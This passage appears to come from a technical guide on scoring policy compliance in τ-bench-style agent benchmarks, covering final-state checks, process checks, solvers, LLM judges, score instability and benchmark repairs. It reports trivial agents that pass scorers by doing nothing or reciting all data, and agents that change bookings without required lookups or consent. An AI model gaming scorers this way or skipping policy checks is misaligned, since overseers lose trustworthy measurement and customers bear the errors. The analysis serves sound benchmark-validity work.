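The witnesses show whether the tasks are still solvable, but they don't make old scores comparable with new ones. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what each change requires. A change to the instructions, tools or resources requires running the agents again, while a correction to a scoring test requires only regrading saved runs. An agent reads the policy as part of its instructions, so adding even one clarifying sentence to the retail policy requires new runs on all 114 tasks.

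## Choosing how to score compliance

A stored run that obeys the policy proves that a task has a solution, but the benchmark's author still needs a way to check whether new runs comply. The τ-bench family relies mostly on final-state scoring, which compares the agent's final database with the one the reference answer produces.

This comparison takes almost no compute and always produces the same result for the same run. But it requires a policy that leads to exactly one final database for each task, and it can't detect anything that doesn't affect that database.

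### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that ends every task immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so a correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes unless the agent must also give the customer a specific figure.

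The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent using GPT-4o. It passes the same tasks on every trial, so its pass^k stays at 38% as k grows, whereas a real agent's falls. Another trivial agent, which recited all the data in its messages, scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail, because the scorer only checks whether the required figure appears in the messages.

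A stricter policy makes this problem worse because more tasks end in refusal. If Ana's shop banned all exchanges, an agent could pass every exchange task by doing nothing. An author who adds prohibitions should therefore run the do-nothing agent again and publish its score, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Reporting refusal tasks separately also helps.

An extra test of the agent's behaviour solves the problem only if a silent agent fails it. The task in which Mei Brown complains about a delay includes the statement "Agent does not offer any compensation", which is true of an agent that says nothing. A silent agent would fail a requirement to tell Mei why she won't get a certificate.

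### Reasonable actions that score zero

Final-state scoring can also fail an agent that took every action in the reference answer. In one trial of Task 27, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued the $150 certificate. Cao reports that the scoring software recorded every reference action as correct. The run still scored 0 because of the flight change, even though the stricter reading of the compensation clause required it.

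The scorer worked as designed here. It compares the whole database to catch unwanted changes, and an agent that makes an unnecessary flight change should normally fail the task. But the comparison can't distinguish a harmful extra change from one that a defensible reading of the policy requires. Someone has to clarify the clause or accept a second result as correct.

In three runs of task 32, the agent upgraded Ivan Rossi and moved him to the nonstop flight in one call instead of two. These runs scored 0, although Cao reports that they reached the same final state as the reference answer.

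That can't be literally true if the scorer compares only databases, since identical databases match however many calls produced them. There are two likely explanations:

- The databases differed in a field that has nothing to do with Ivan's trip. For example, if the tool records a payment for each call, two calls might leave charges of $300 and $60, and one call a single charge of $360. Ivan would have the same seats and pay the same total, but the databases wouldn't match.
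- The scorer also compared the agent's calls with the reference calls. The τ²-bench software can do this. Task 27 shows that matching calls are not enough for a pass, but not whether they are necessary.

Cao doesn't report which field or test failed. An author who sees a result like this can replay both versions on fresh copies of the database and list the differences. Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), does this automatically. Its scorer reports each wrong value, missing row and unexpected record, so a person can judge whether the differences matter.

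These comparisons sometimes include incidental records. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, report that the banking domain once failed runs for making one extra, valid lookup, a fault its maintainers have since fixed. If payments turn out to be the cause in Task 32, the scorer should compare the total paid, unless the task's author wants two calls, in which case the policy should require them.

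### Errors by the simulated customer

The simulated user sometimes departs from its script. Suppose Ana is scripted to pay by credit card but agrees when the agent offers to use her gift card. The agent does what she agreed to, but the run scores 0 because the database records the wrong payment method. The failure looks like the agent's unless someone compares the conversation with the script.

The software that runs the conversation can cause similar failures by ending it too soon. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), an agent can end a run only by sending a separate signal to a recipient that never replies. Without this rule, a question to the customer might end the run before the customer hears it.

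Cao excludes failures caused by the simulated user from the count of loopholes, but doesn't report how many of these failures there were. That number matters more when the simulated user's script has to make up for an unclear policy. For example, the τ³-bench revision added an instruction for one simulated customer never to accept an upgrade, so the score is now fair only if the customer obeys it.

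An author can look for these errors by having a person or another model compare the customer's messages with the script, then discarding and repeating the affected trials. Checking only failed runs would raise the scores unfairly, because it would miss passes in which the simulated customer accidentally helped the agent, for instance by revealing a detail it should have withheld.

### Two kinds of validity

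Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is useful for sorting these errors. They drew it up after studying 17 widely used benchmarks, and it has two main criteria:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the scorer reports success if and only if the agent really completed the task.

They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found seven with faults of each kind. The errors discussed so far sort as follows:

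| Error | Effect on the score | Criterion it violates |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does nothing on a refusal task | Undeserved pass | Either, depending on the task's goal |
| An agent changes data without the required consent | Undeserved pass | Outcome validity |
| An agent follows another defensible reading (Task 27) | Undeserved failure | Outcome validity |
| An agent makes one call instead of two (Task 32) | Undeserved failure | Outcome validity, unless the policy requires two calls |
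| An over-specified check rejects a good solution | Undeserved failure | Outcome validity |
| The simulated customer departs from the script | Either | Task validity |
| The policy permits no solution | Undeserved failure | Task validity |

Zhu and colleagues place the do-nothing agent under both criteria. If the goal is only to leave the booking alone, success is the correct score, but the author needs a better task because this one doesn't require any knowledge of the airline's rules. If the agent is also supposed to explain the refusal, the silent agent hasn't completed the task, so success is the wrong score and the author needs a better scoring test.

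The checklist requires the reference answer to include every final state that a successful agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues marked τ-bench as meeting this requirement because each task has a "unique" final database. Tasks 27 and 32 appear to be exceptions. Cao examined a later version of the benchmark, so the two assessments don't strictly contradict each other, but confirming uniqueness requires auditing the policy as well as inspecting the scorer.

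Scoring errors are also common outside the airline domain. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, including the retail part of τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

Errors at that rate hide real differences between agents. Suppose a scorer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the run was good or bad. An agent with a true success rate s then has an expected score of

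s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

With an error rate of e = 0.185 in both directions, agents that truly succeed 90% and 80% of the time would score about 75% and 69%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 6.3 points. Real scorers don't err equally in both directions, and some errors affect one agent more than another, which can also change the ranking.

### Accepting several final states

An author who can't rewrite an unclear clause can store more than one acceptable database and pass any run that matches one of them. In Task 2, where Noah Muller's flight is late, only one of the two databases would contain his $50 certificate.

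GPT-5 withheld the certificate in all four trials of Task 2 and three of Task 27. If the scorer had accepted an unchanged database on both tasks, GPT-5 would have gained up to seven passes in its 200 airline runs, or 3.5 percentage points.

But the do-nothing agent also leaves the database unchanged, so it would now pass both tasks. Kimi's broken runs, which never reached the question of compensation, would pass too unless the scorer separately failed runs that end in tool errors. Each "no change" answer that the author accepts makes the task easier to pass without understanding it.

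The list of answers can also grow quickly. Three independent ambiguities with two readings each produce up to 2³ = 8 databases. GPT-5's other trial on Task 27 might still not match any of them, because it changed the flights and the author would have had to predict which flights GPT-5 would choose.

Comparing a few more databases takes almost no computation, so the effort goes into working out the alternatives. The method works with an imprecise policy only where someone has already found the ambiguity, and its error rate depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. It also scores each task separately, so an agent could give Noah a certificate, refuse one to another customer in the same position, and pass both tasks.

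### Checking the agent's steps

A process check examines what the agent did during the run, such as whether it looked up a booking before cancelling it. This check can catch violations that leave the final database correct.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent skips a check and happens to get the right result. Suppose Ana asks to cancel a flight she says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels it without opening the reservation. She was telling the truth, so the policy allows the cancellation and the run passes, but the agent would also have cancelled the ticket of a customer who was lying.

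Their method reuses the guards that Zwerdling and colleagues generated from the airline policy, but applies them after the run, when they can't influence the agent:

1. Find each tool call that changed the database.
2. Run the guard for that tool with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard has to look up a fact, search the earlier part of the run for a lookup that gave the agent the same information.
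4. If there isn't one, mark the call as a near-miss, provided that the final database is correct.

Any lookup that supplied the fact is good enough. For example, an agent can learn that Ana's ticket is in business class from her reservation or from a list of all her bookings. This makes the test fairer than one that requires a particular sequence of calls.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of the 50 tasks in a corrected version of the airline domain. Of the runs in which the agent tried to change data, 8% to 17% were near-misses. GPT-5 had the highest rate, with 17 near-misses in 98 such runs. In the most common omission, the agent changed a customer's flights without checking that the new flight was available.

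*PolicyGuide* reports higher figures. In passing runs, a plain agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because *PolicyGuide* counts individual calls and one run can contain several. Both suggest that final-state scoring misses a good deal of careless behaviour.

#### How accurate the checks are

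One of the *Near-Miss* researchers read roughly 400 runs and found near-misses in 7% of them. The results of a search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of these judgments. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex also flagged every near-miss, but only 41% of its flags were correct for one agent and 35% for the other, so it would have put the near-miss rates at 17% and 20% instead of 7%.

So a process check can be very accurate or mostly wrong, depending on which model wrote the code. The perfect result also somewhat overstates that program's accuracy, because the researchers chose it using the same 400 runs they tested it on, which contained only about 28 near-misses. A benchmark author should label a sample of runs by hand, use it to choose a program, and then test that program on a fresh sample.

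The program takes little compute to run once written. Rabinovich and colleagues also tried asking a language model to search each run directly, which requires extra model calls for every run and every change. Between 74% and 100% of its alarms were correct, and it found between 71% and 100% of the near-misses.

#### What the policy has to specify

Process checks need a policy that is precise about steps as well as results. If the policy only says that an agent may cancel within 24 hours of booking, an agent that takes an honest customer's word for the booking time and cancels has arguably complied, but the same run is a violation if the policy tells the agent to verify the time first. A guard that looks up the time doesn't show which rule the author meant.

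Imprecise rules about steps can change the results considerably. In Yu and colleagues' retail runs, the violation rate more than halved when one "yes" could cover several changes. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that automatically extracts rules from the agent's prompt and tests whole runs against them. Such a tool saves work, but the benchmark's author still has to check how it interpreted any unclear rule.

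Checks on single steps can also miss what *Compositional Policy Violations* calls a "Cumulative Sum Violation", so the checker has to add up amounts across steps. For example, if the agent may refund at most $50 at a time and $100 a day, three $40 refunds in one day each stay under the first limit but together exceed the second.

For some rules, changing the script is simpler than adding a process check. The author can write two versions of Ana's task, one where she booked this morning and another where she falsely says she did. An agent that doesn't look up the reservation will treat both the same way and fail at least one. Final-state scoring can then detect the skipped lookup, though this requires an extra task. This doesn't work for consent, because the database is the same whether or not the agent asked.

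### Checking a run with a solver

The logical constraints that block calls during a run can also score the run afterwards. The solver checks whether each change the agent made was consistent with the policy and with the facts in the database and conversation.

This doesn't require a list of acceptable final databases, because a constraint that allows any flight change the customer requested will accept whichever flight the agent chose. But the solver tests only whether the agent broke a rule, not whether it helped the customer. An agent that wrongly refuses every request makes no forbidden changes, so the benchmark still needs to test the result.

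Published error rates for this use of solvers seem to be lacking. Winston and colleagues measured how their solver affected agents during a run, which is a different question. The nearest evidence comes from other programs that encode written rules, several of which Xiao and Cai found to be wrong:

- In a benchmark about tax calculations, the reference program left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero on one line. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 reference answers, or 9%.
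- In an office benchmark, the policy allowed at most one hour between two scheduled requests, but the scoring program allowed 24 hours.
- In a benchmark about legal rules, a program counted a dependent twice and forgot the taxpayer. Each should have brought a $2,000 exemption, so the total of $4,000 was correct anyway.

The last example shows that a program can give the right answer without encoding the right rule. An author should therefore test the constraints on cases that change one fact at a time, such as the same taxpayer without the dependent.

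Once the constraints are written, checking them against stored data takes little work. Checking facts from the conversation takes more, because a language model usually has to extract them, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the solver's results.

A single translation imposes one reading on an imprecise policy. An author could instead encode both readings of a disputed clause and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the change is clearly forbidden or clearly permitted. If they differ, a person can review the run, or the author can accept the change as defensible. This works only for ambiguities the author has noticed.

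### Using a language model as a judge

Some requirements depend on the meaning of a message. In one task from the office benchmark *TheAgentCompany*, the agent has to tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai gave the scorer messages with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget. The messages received full credit because the scorer only searched for the totals.

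A language model acting as judge can read the whole message. The author gives it the run, the policy and a question or grading scale, and it returns a verdict. But a judge can make mistakes that a simple comparison wouldn't. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the correct travel time was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer whose two figures added up to 53.

Judges can also be unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model to score runs, and the results ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. They attribute the spread to the scoring, but some of it could come from the agent if the agent was also rerun each time.

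Limiting what the judge decides gave better results in the Tool-Veritas benchmark. Ordinary code first tests facts such as whether a record changed. The judge then assesses only what code can't, such as whether the agent clearly confirmed the change, and it can't overrule a failed test. This method agreed with experts on 95.5% of runs. The researchers measured this on their own benchmark, whose tasks may be easier to score, so it doesn't prove that the method would do as well on an airline policy.

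Many benchmarks may not need a judge for most tasks. Thinkingbox uses a written grading question in only 30 of its 507 cases. When a judge is needed, a narrow question is easier to check than a general one. A judge can give a definite answer to "Did the agent suggest an upgrade before Ana mentioned it?" but has to interpret every clause of the policy to answer "Did the agent respect the policy?"

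Judging takes at least one model call per run, and people have to check a sample of the verdicts. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, expert review took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reading all 600 airline runs in Cao's data would take about 108 hours, and reading a sample of 60 would take about 11.

A judge will return a verdict even when the policy is imprecise. That is dangerous if the policy's author intended one reading, because the judge may apply another without saying so. It is more useful when the author left a decision open on purpose and wants to assess the agent's reasons. Even then, people may disagree on the grade, as the experts in Borkakoty and colleagues' study often did.

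### Matching the scoring to the policy

Most benchmarks will need a combination, because one policy often contains several kinds of rules. The last column lists what the author should test before relying on the scores.

| Kind of policy | Suitable scoring | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules about results | Final-state scoring with one reference answer | Whether irrelevant fields can cause a failure |
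| Severe rules that make refusal correct in many tasks | Final-state scoring, plus a test that the agent explained the refusal | How many tasks the do-nothing agent passes |
| Precise rules about steps, such as getting consent | Final-state scoring and process checks | Whether the checks agree with hand-labelled runs |
| Precise but complex conditions on stored data | Final-state scoring and a solver-based check | Whether the constraints give the right answer when one fact changes |
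| A few known ambiguities that the author can't remove | Several accepted final states | Whether an accepted "no change" lets careless agents pass |
| Decisions left open on purpose | Code for the facts, then a judge with narrow questions | How often the judge agrees with people and with itself |
| Ambiguities that the author can remove | Rewrite the policy before choosing a method | Whether the new wording leaves one correct result |

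## Measuring the instability and checking cost a policy adds

Whatever scoring method a benchmark uses, someone has to check that the policy's rules work together and that each task has only one correct result. A policy can also make scores unstable, so that an agent passes a task on one trial and fails it on the next. An author can measure both the checking work and the instability, although it's easy to blame the policy for instability that has another cause.

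### What it costs to check the tasks

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each of the 115 retail tasks to validate them, for a total of at least 4,600 runs. They do not report how many runs they used to validate the airline tasks, which have the more complex policy.

The runs were probably the cheaper part of the work. With GPT-4o as the agent, a retail run cost about $0.61, including the simulated customer, so 4,600 runs would cost about $2,800. Input text made up 96% of the agent's cost, mostly because the policy and tool descriptions are long, so a longer policy makes every run more expensive.

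The cost of running a benchmark varies widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the cost of running the 50 airline tasks once, from $2.00 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1. Forty runs per task would have cost $80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about $7,200 with Claude Opus 4.1.

A person then has to find out why the runs failed. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's script. The agent was at fault in the other 36.

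Inspecting only the tasks with low success, as Yao and colleagues did, can also miss ambiguous clauses. Suppose a clause has two defensible readings and GPT-4 Turbo always chooses the first. Yao and colleagues often made the reference answer by copying and editing an agent's actions, so the first reading could become the "correct" one. The task would then have a high success rate and nobody would inspect it. They acknowledge some bias from refining the scripts with a single model. Using several models for validation would reduce the problem.

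### Why checking grows faster than the policy

The author also has to check whether the clauses affect one another. A policy with n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clauses. Cao's counts of conditional clauses give these totals:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional clauses | 24 | 13 |
| Pairs of clauses | 276 | 78 |
| Time at five minutes a pair | 23 hours | 6.5 hours |

The five minutes is an assumption for illustration. The airline policy has 1.8 times as many conditional clauses as the retail policy but 3.5 times as many pairs to compare. A 25th clause would add two hours of checking, because the author would have to compare it with the other 24.

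Some problems involve three clauses. For example, whether a basic economy customer can upgrade to business class and then cancel depends on the restriction on basic economy, the permission to change cabin and the cancellation rule. The airline policy has 2,024 groups of three clauses, which would take about 169 hours to check at the same speed.

The actual work should be much less than this, because many clauses are unrelated. If the 24 airline clauses fell into four unrelated groups of six, there would be only 4 × 15 = 60 pairs to check, fewer than in retail. The amount of checking therefore depends more on the number of connections between clauses than on the length of the policy.

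An author can save time by listing the facts that each clause uses or changes, then checking only the pairs of clauses that share a fact. For example, an upgrade changes the passenger's cabin, which the cancellation, baggage and compensation rules all use, so the author should check the upgrade clause against each of them.

### Whether loopholes make scores unstable

The audit had linked seven of the 50 airline tasks to loopholes, and Cao compared those seven with the other 43. Each of three models tried every task four times.

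| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected tasks | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 37% |
| Other 43 tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% | 51% |
| Gap in points | 32.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 14 |

Cao also measured how much the results varied between trials. If a model passes a task in a share p of its trials, the variance of those results is

p(1 − p).

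For a model that passes two of four trials, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. One pass in four gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Four passes or four failures give 0. The average was 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others. Cao concludes that loopholes make models less consistent.

That conclusion is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than these averages suggest. GPT-5's gap depends on only 28 trials of the affected tasks. The standard error is the typical amount by which a measured figure differs from the true one by chance, and a gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. If all the trials were independent, the standard error of GPT-5's gap would be about 10 points, so a gap of 32 points would be convincing.

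But each task was run four times, and the repeated trials aren't independent. GPT-5 failed Task 2 (Noah Muller's delayed flight) all four times because it read the compensation clause the same way each time, which is closer to one piece of evidence than four. Counting each task once raises the standard error to as much as 16 points and makes the gap borderline significant. Cao's confidence-interval method resamples individual trials, so it would make the result look more certain than it is. The other two models' gaps could easily be due to chance.

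Cao selected the tasks using an audit that confirmed loopholes only on tasks with a failed run, so an ambiguous task that all three models always passed would have counted among the other 43. This selection would lower the affected group's success rate and raise its variance even if ambiguity had no effect. A fairer comparison would exclude tasks with 12 passes out of 12 from the other group too.

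#### What the variance can't show

The variance on a task depends entirely on how many trials the model passed, so it isn't separate evidence of ambiguity. It shows only that models more often passed some trials and failed others on the affected tasks. This happened in 11 of the 21 combinations of model and affected task (52%). Cao's average implies that it happened in 35 to 47 of the 129 other combinations (27% to 36%).

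Mixed results could come from an ambiguous policy or from a difficult task with a clear policy. If an agent adds up four fares correctly half the time, its variance is close to the maximum even though nobody disagrees about the right total. The difference in variance is also only about one and a half standard errors when each affected task counts once.

Conversely, a task can have zero variance and still be faulty, because every agent may fail against the same questionable reference answer. Agents failed all 12 trials of Task 27, the one with the disputed $150 certificate, so it counts as perfectly stable. Leaving it out would raise the average variance of the affected tasks from 0.110 to 0.128.

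Cao's best argument that the affected tasks aren't simply difficult is that GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest gap. Cao argues that harder tasks should affect a stronger model less. But the three models passed similar numbers of the 28 affected trials (9, 12 and 10), and GPT-5's gap is larger mainly because it did better on the other tasks. Faulty reference answers could cause this pattern, but so could tasks that were too hard for all three models.

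#### Evidence from cleaned tasks

If faulty tasks cause much of the instability, removing them should make agents more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this with the original airline tasks. They ran each task five times and compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 that remained after they excluded those with known errors. Their measure of consistency for a task is

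(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p),

or 1 minus four times the variance. It is 1 if all the trials have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. Cao's averages correspond to 0.56 on the affected tasks and 0.73 on the others.

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve consistency. This doesn't refute Cao, because the excluded tasks had several kinds of error. If a task's reference answer is plainly wrong, agents may fail it every time, and removing such a task lowers average consistency. But the result does mean that cleaning a benchmark won't necessarily make its scores more stable.

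Agents can also be quite unstable on the cleaned tasks. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with outcome consistency between 0.31 and 0.77. If the page uses the same formula, eight of them were less consistent than Cao's models were on the affected tasks, though the comparison is rough because it involves different agents and a fifth trial. The second most consistent agent, at 0.69, passed only 32.1% of its trials, while another passed 78.5% with a consistency of 0.50. An agent can be consistent by always failing the same tasks, so a benchmark should report consistency beside the success rate.

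### What 50 tasks can distinguish

Suppose an agent tries each of 50 tasks once and passes half of them. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 points. Its true success rate on tasks of this kind could reasonably be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If a second agent has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 points. They would have to differ by about 20 points, or ten tasks, for the result to be clear.

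In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. They differ by one task, so the ranking means little. Opus 4.1 scored 32% in its "High" setting, and that 22-point gap is probably not due to chance if considered alone. But the table has 14 rows, which allow 91 comparisons, so a few large gaps could arise by chance.

Comparing the agents task by task helps because tasks that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Suppose that both get the same result on 40 tasks, the first alone passes eight, and the second alone passes two. The scores differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 6 instead of 10, so the difference is close to two standard errors.

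Repeating the tasks also helps, but how much depends on what the author wants to know. If n is the number of tasks and m the number of trials per task, the standard error is

√((B + W/m) / n),

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between trials of the same task. Cao's airline results imply that B is about 0.145 and W about 0.10. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, this gives:

| Trials per task | Standard error for airline requests in general | Standard error for these 50 tasks |
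|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 5.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 5.4 points | 0.7 points |

The last column leaves out B because the tasks are fixed. GPT-5 beat Kimi by 12.5 points over all 50 tasks. That lead is about four standard errors for those tasks alone, but only about one and a half for airline requests in general. A task-by-task comparison might make the difference clearer. Extra trials can't make up for having few tasks. With one trial per task, an author would need about 800 tasks for a five-point difference to reach two standard errors.

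More trials also don't correct a faulty task. If the reference answers for the seven affected tasks are wrong, running 40 trials per task would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Leaving those tasks out raises GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5%, but the other two models' scores by less than one point each.

### A policy with 698 documents

The banking domain in *τ-Knowledge* is a much larger test of the burden a complex policy adds. Shi and colleagues gave it 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, which the agent has to search for product details, procedures and even the names of some tools. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

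The 698 documents form 243,253 pairs. Comparing every pair at five minutes each would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Shi and colleagues avoided this by first creating a structured database of products and rules, then using language models to turn it into documents. They added connections between products only when a task needed them. They could also test facts directly in the database, such as whether only one savings account met a customer's requirements.

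This makes product facts easier to check, but some procedures still interact. For example, more specific documents may override the agent's general instructions on when to transfer a customer to a human, so neither an agent nor an auditor can be sure of the correct action from the general instructions alone.

#### How scores have changed

When the banking tasks were released in March 2026, the best agent passed about 25% of them. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents, the best score was only 40%. Sierra concludes in its announcement that agents have trouble finding the rules and also understanding and applying them.

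Scores have since risen. In Sierra's later update on τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on one trial and 20.6% on all four. Sierra compares the 20.6% with 9.3% at launch, but the paper reports 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with another search method, so the improvement in reliability may be smaller than Sierra suggests.

Newer models have scored higher still. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports the company's own tests, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third is less than one of the 97 tasks, so we shouldn't draw conclusions from the order. Different test conditions may explain some of the increase since the release.

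#### Whether the agents or the tasks are at fault

Shi and colleagues checked the tasks more thoroughly than the original τ-bench team reports doing. Two reviewers, neither of whom had created the tasks, independently checked each final database and set of required documents. They also worked through at least one valid solution per task by hand. Two annotators then examined 194 runs and found serious errors by the simulated customer in four, or about 2%, which is too few to explain a failure rate of 75%.

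Agents also can't earn much credit by doing nothing. Without access to the documents, they passed about 2% of tasks on average, while a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the original airline tasks.

Other evidence is less informative. Giving the agent the right documents separates bad searching from other causes of failure, but the agent would still fail if the reference answer were wrong. After their main experiments, Shi and colleagues reviewed the runs for shortcuts that let agents pass unfairly, but they don't describe a similar search for correct runs that were marked as failures. They also used language models to explain the failures, with the task specification as a guide, which could easily hide errors in the specification.

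One of their sample tasks shows both real difficulty and a possible fault. Jordan Chen wants to close two accounts and open a business account and a savings account. If the agent closes an account first, the bank's rules prevent it from opening the business account. If it closes his old checking account before opening the savings account, his only remaining account is 12 days old, and the rules require 14. An agent can find an order that works by combining these rules, so failing to find one is the agent's fault.

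The amounts are less clear. In his script, Jordan says he can keep about $2,500 to $3,000 in savings. The reference answer moves $2,500 from his old checking account to savings and $1,000 to the business account. If nothing in the documents or the rest of the task settles the amounts, an agent that moved $2,700 to savings would fail despite making a reasonable choice.

The later scores limit how many tasks can be broken. An average of 51.3% over 97 tasks means Qwen3.8 Max passed at least 50 different tasks at least once. The best agent averaged about 25% at release, so many of the early failures were probably due to the agents. But some of the rise could come from repairs, since the maintainers have fixed a scoring fault that penalised valid lookups. The remaining tasks may be hard, faulty or both, and an auditor should start with those that no model has passed.

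### A measurement plan

An author can measure how much instability a policy adds by having people check the answers independently and then running the agents repeatedly. The checks come first because people who have seen the agents' failures may judge the tasks differently.

1. **Identify doubtful tasks before running agents.** Two people who didn't write the tasks should each work out the correct final database from the policy, the customer's script and the stored data, without seeing the reference answer. This is a stricter test than asking them to approve an existing answer. A task is doubtful if they disagree with each other or with the reference. The author should report agreement on refusal tasks separately, since chance agreement is more likely there.

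2. **Run each task at least eight times with several agents.** If an agent passes a task 80% of the time, four trials will all have the same result in 41% of cases, making the task look stable. With eight trials, this falls to 17%. Three agents and 50 airline tasks would require 1,200 runs, which would cost between $48 and about $4,300 at the 2025 prices.

3. **Report the doubtful tasks separately.** Princeton already publishes results for the 26 cleaned airline tasks and for all 50. An author should do the same for the doubtful tasks, the remaining tasks and the whole benchmark, with the success rate, consistency and number of tasks that every agent always fails. Standard errors should count each task once, however many trials it has.

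4. **Read the runs behind unusual patterns.** The pattern of results gives a clue about what to check first:

| Result | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Every agent fails every trial | The reference answer and whether the policy permits a solution |
| One agent usually passes and another usually fails | Whether they read the same clause differently |
| One agent passes some trials and fails others | Whether its reading changes, or it makes ordinary mistakes |
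| Every agent passes every trial | Whether agents can pass without following the policy |

5. **Change the wording and repeat the runs.** Comparing doubtful tasks with other tasks can't rule out differences in difficulty, so the author should run the same agents on the same tasks with the old and new policies.

Finally, the author calculates the change in success and consistency on each task. Shi and colleagues compared search methods with a paired bootstrap, which also suits this comparison. A program draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average change. After 1,000 draws, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Each time the program draws a task, it should include all the agents' results on that task, because those results aren't independent.

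If the wording caused the instability, consistency should improve on the doubtful tasks and stay about the same on the others. If it improves equally on both, the cause is probably something else that changed between the two sets of runs, such as an update to the model that simulates the customer.

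## Repairing a benchmark whose policy is too loose or too strict

An author who has traced unfair scores to particular tasks or clauses can drop the task, edit it, or edit the policy. Three groups have repaired τ-bench's airline domain in different ways, and Cao has proposed a fourth repair, so we can compare the options on much the same tasks.

### Four repairs to one domain

| Repair | What changed | Effect on scores | Main cost |
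|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's reduced set | 24 of 50 tasks dropped | 13 agents average 62% on the reduced set and 44% on all 50 tasks | Half the tests are gone |
| τ-Bench Verified, from *SABER* | Answers corrected and scripts extended | GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9% | People reviewed every task by hand |
| Sierra's τ³-bench | 29 tasks edited, policy unchanged | The announcement gives none | Future tasks can run into the same unclear clauses |
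| Cao's sentences | Policy clarified, tasks unchanged | Untested | Every answer needs checking and every agent needs new runs |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team at Princeton chose the quickest repair, leaving out tasks with wrong answers, answers that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, or past dates that make the request impossible. Dropping a task requires no rewriting or new runs, because anyone with the saved results can recalculate the average.

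Princeton's page for all 50 tasks lists 13 agents with success rates from 21.3% to 58.8%. Its page for the reduced set also lists 13 agents, with rates from 32.1% to 83.1%. If they are the same agents, they passed about 25% of their trials on the dropped tasks.

The smaller set is fairer, but it probably isn't better at telling agents apart. The standard deviation of the 13 scores grew by 38%, from 11.7 to 16.2 points, but an average over 26 tasks also has a standard error about 39% larger than an average over 50, so the noise grew in about the same proportion as the spread. The smaller set may also test less of the policy. Princeton excluded some tasks because certificates were issued without the required preconditions, so the tasks that tested the compensation clause may be gone.

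*SABER* kept all the tasks and reviewed each one by hand. It judged that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts lacked details that affect the answer. It extended the scripts and corrected the reference answers of 24 airline tasks. Princeton dropped 24 tasks and cites *SABER*, so the two groups may have found the same faults and treated them differently.

In five of the 24 tasks, Cuadron and colleagues accept more than one result or sequence of actions. For example, one new booking for three passengers can include zero, three, six or nine checked bags. The paper's introduction mentions clarifying policies, but all the corrections it lists are to reference answers.

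Even a careful review can introduce errors. In one task, a customer claims that someone has already approved his cancellation by phone. The old answer was only to look up the booking, and the revised answer is to cancel it. Earlier approval is not one of the four cancellation conditions in the τ²-bench policy. Unless the booking qualified in some other way, an agent that follows the policy would now fail the task.

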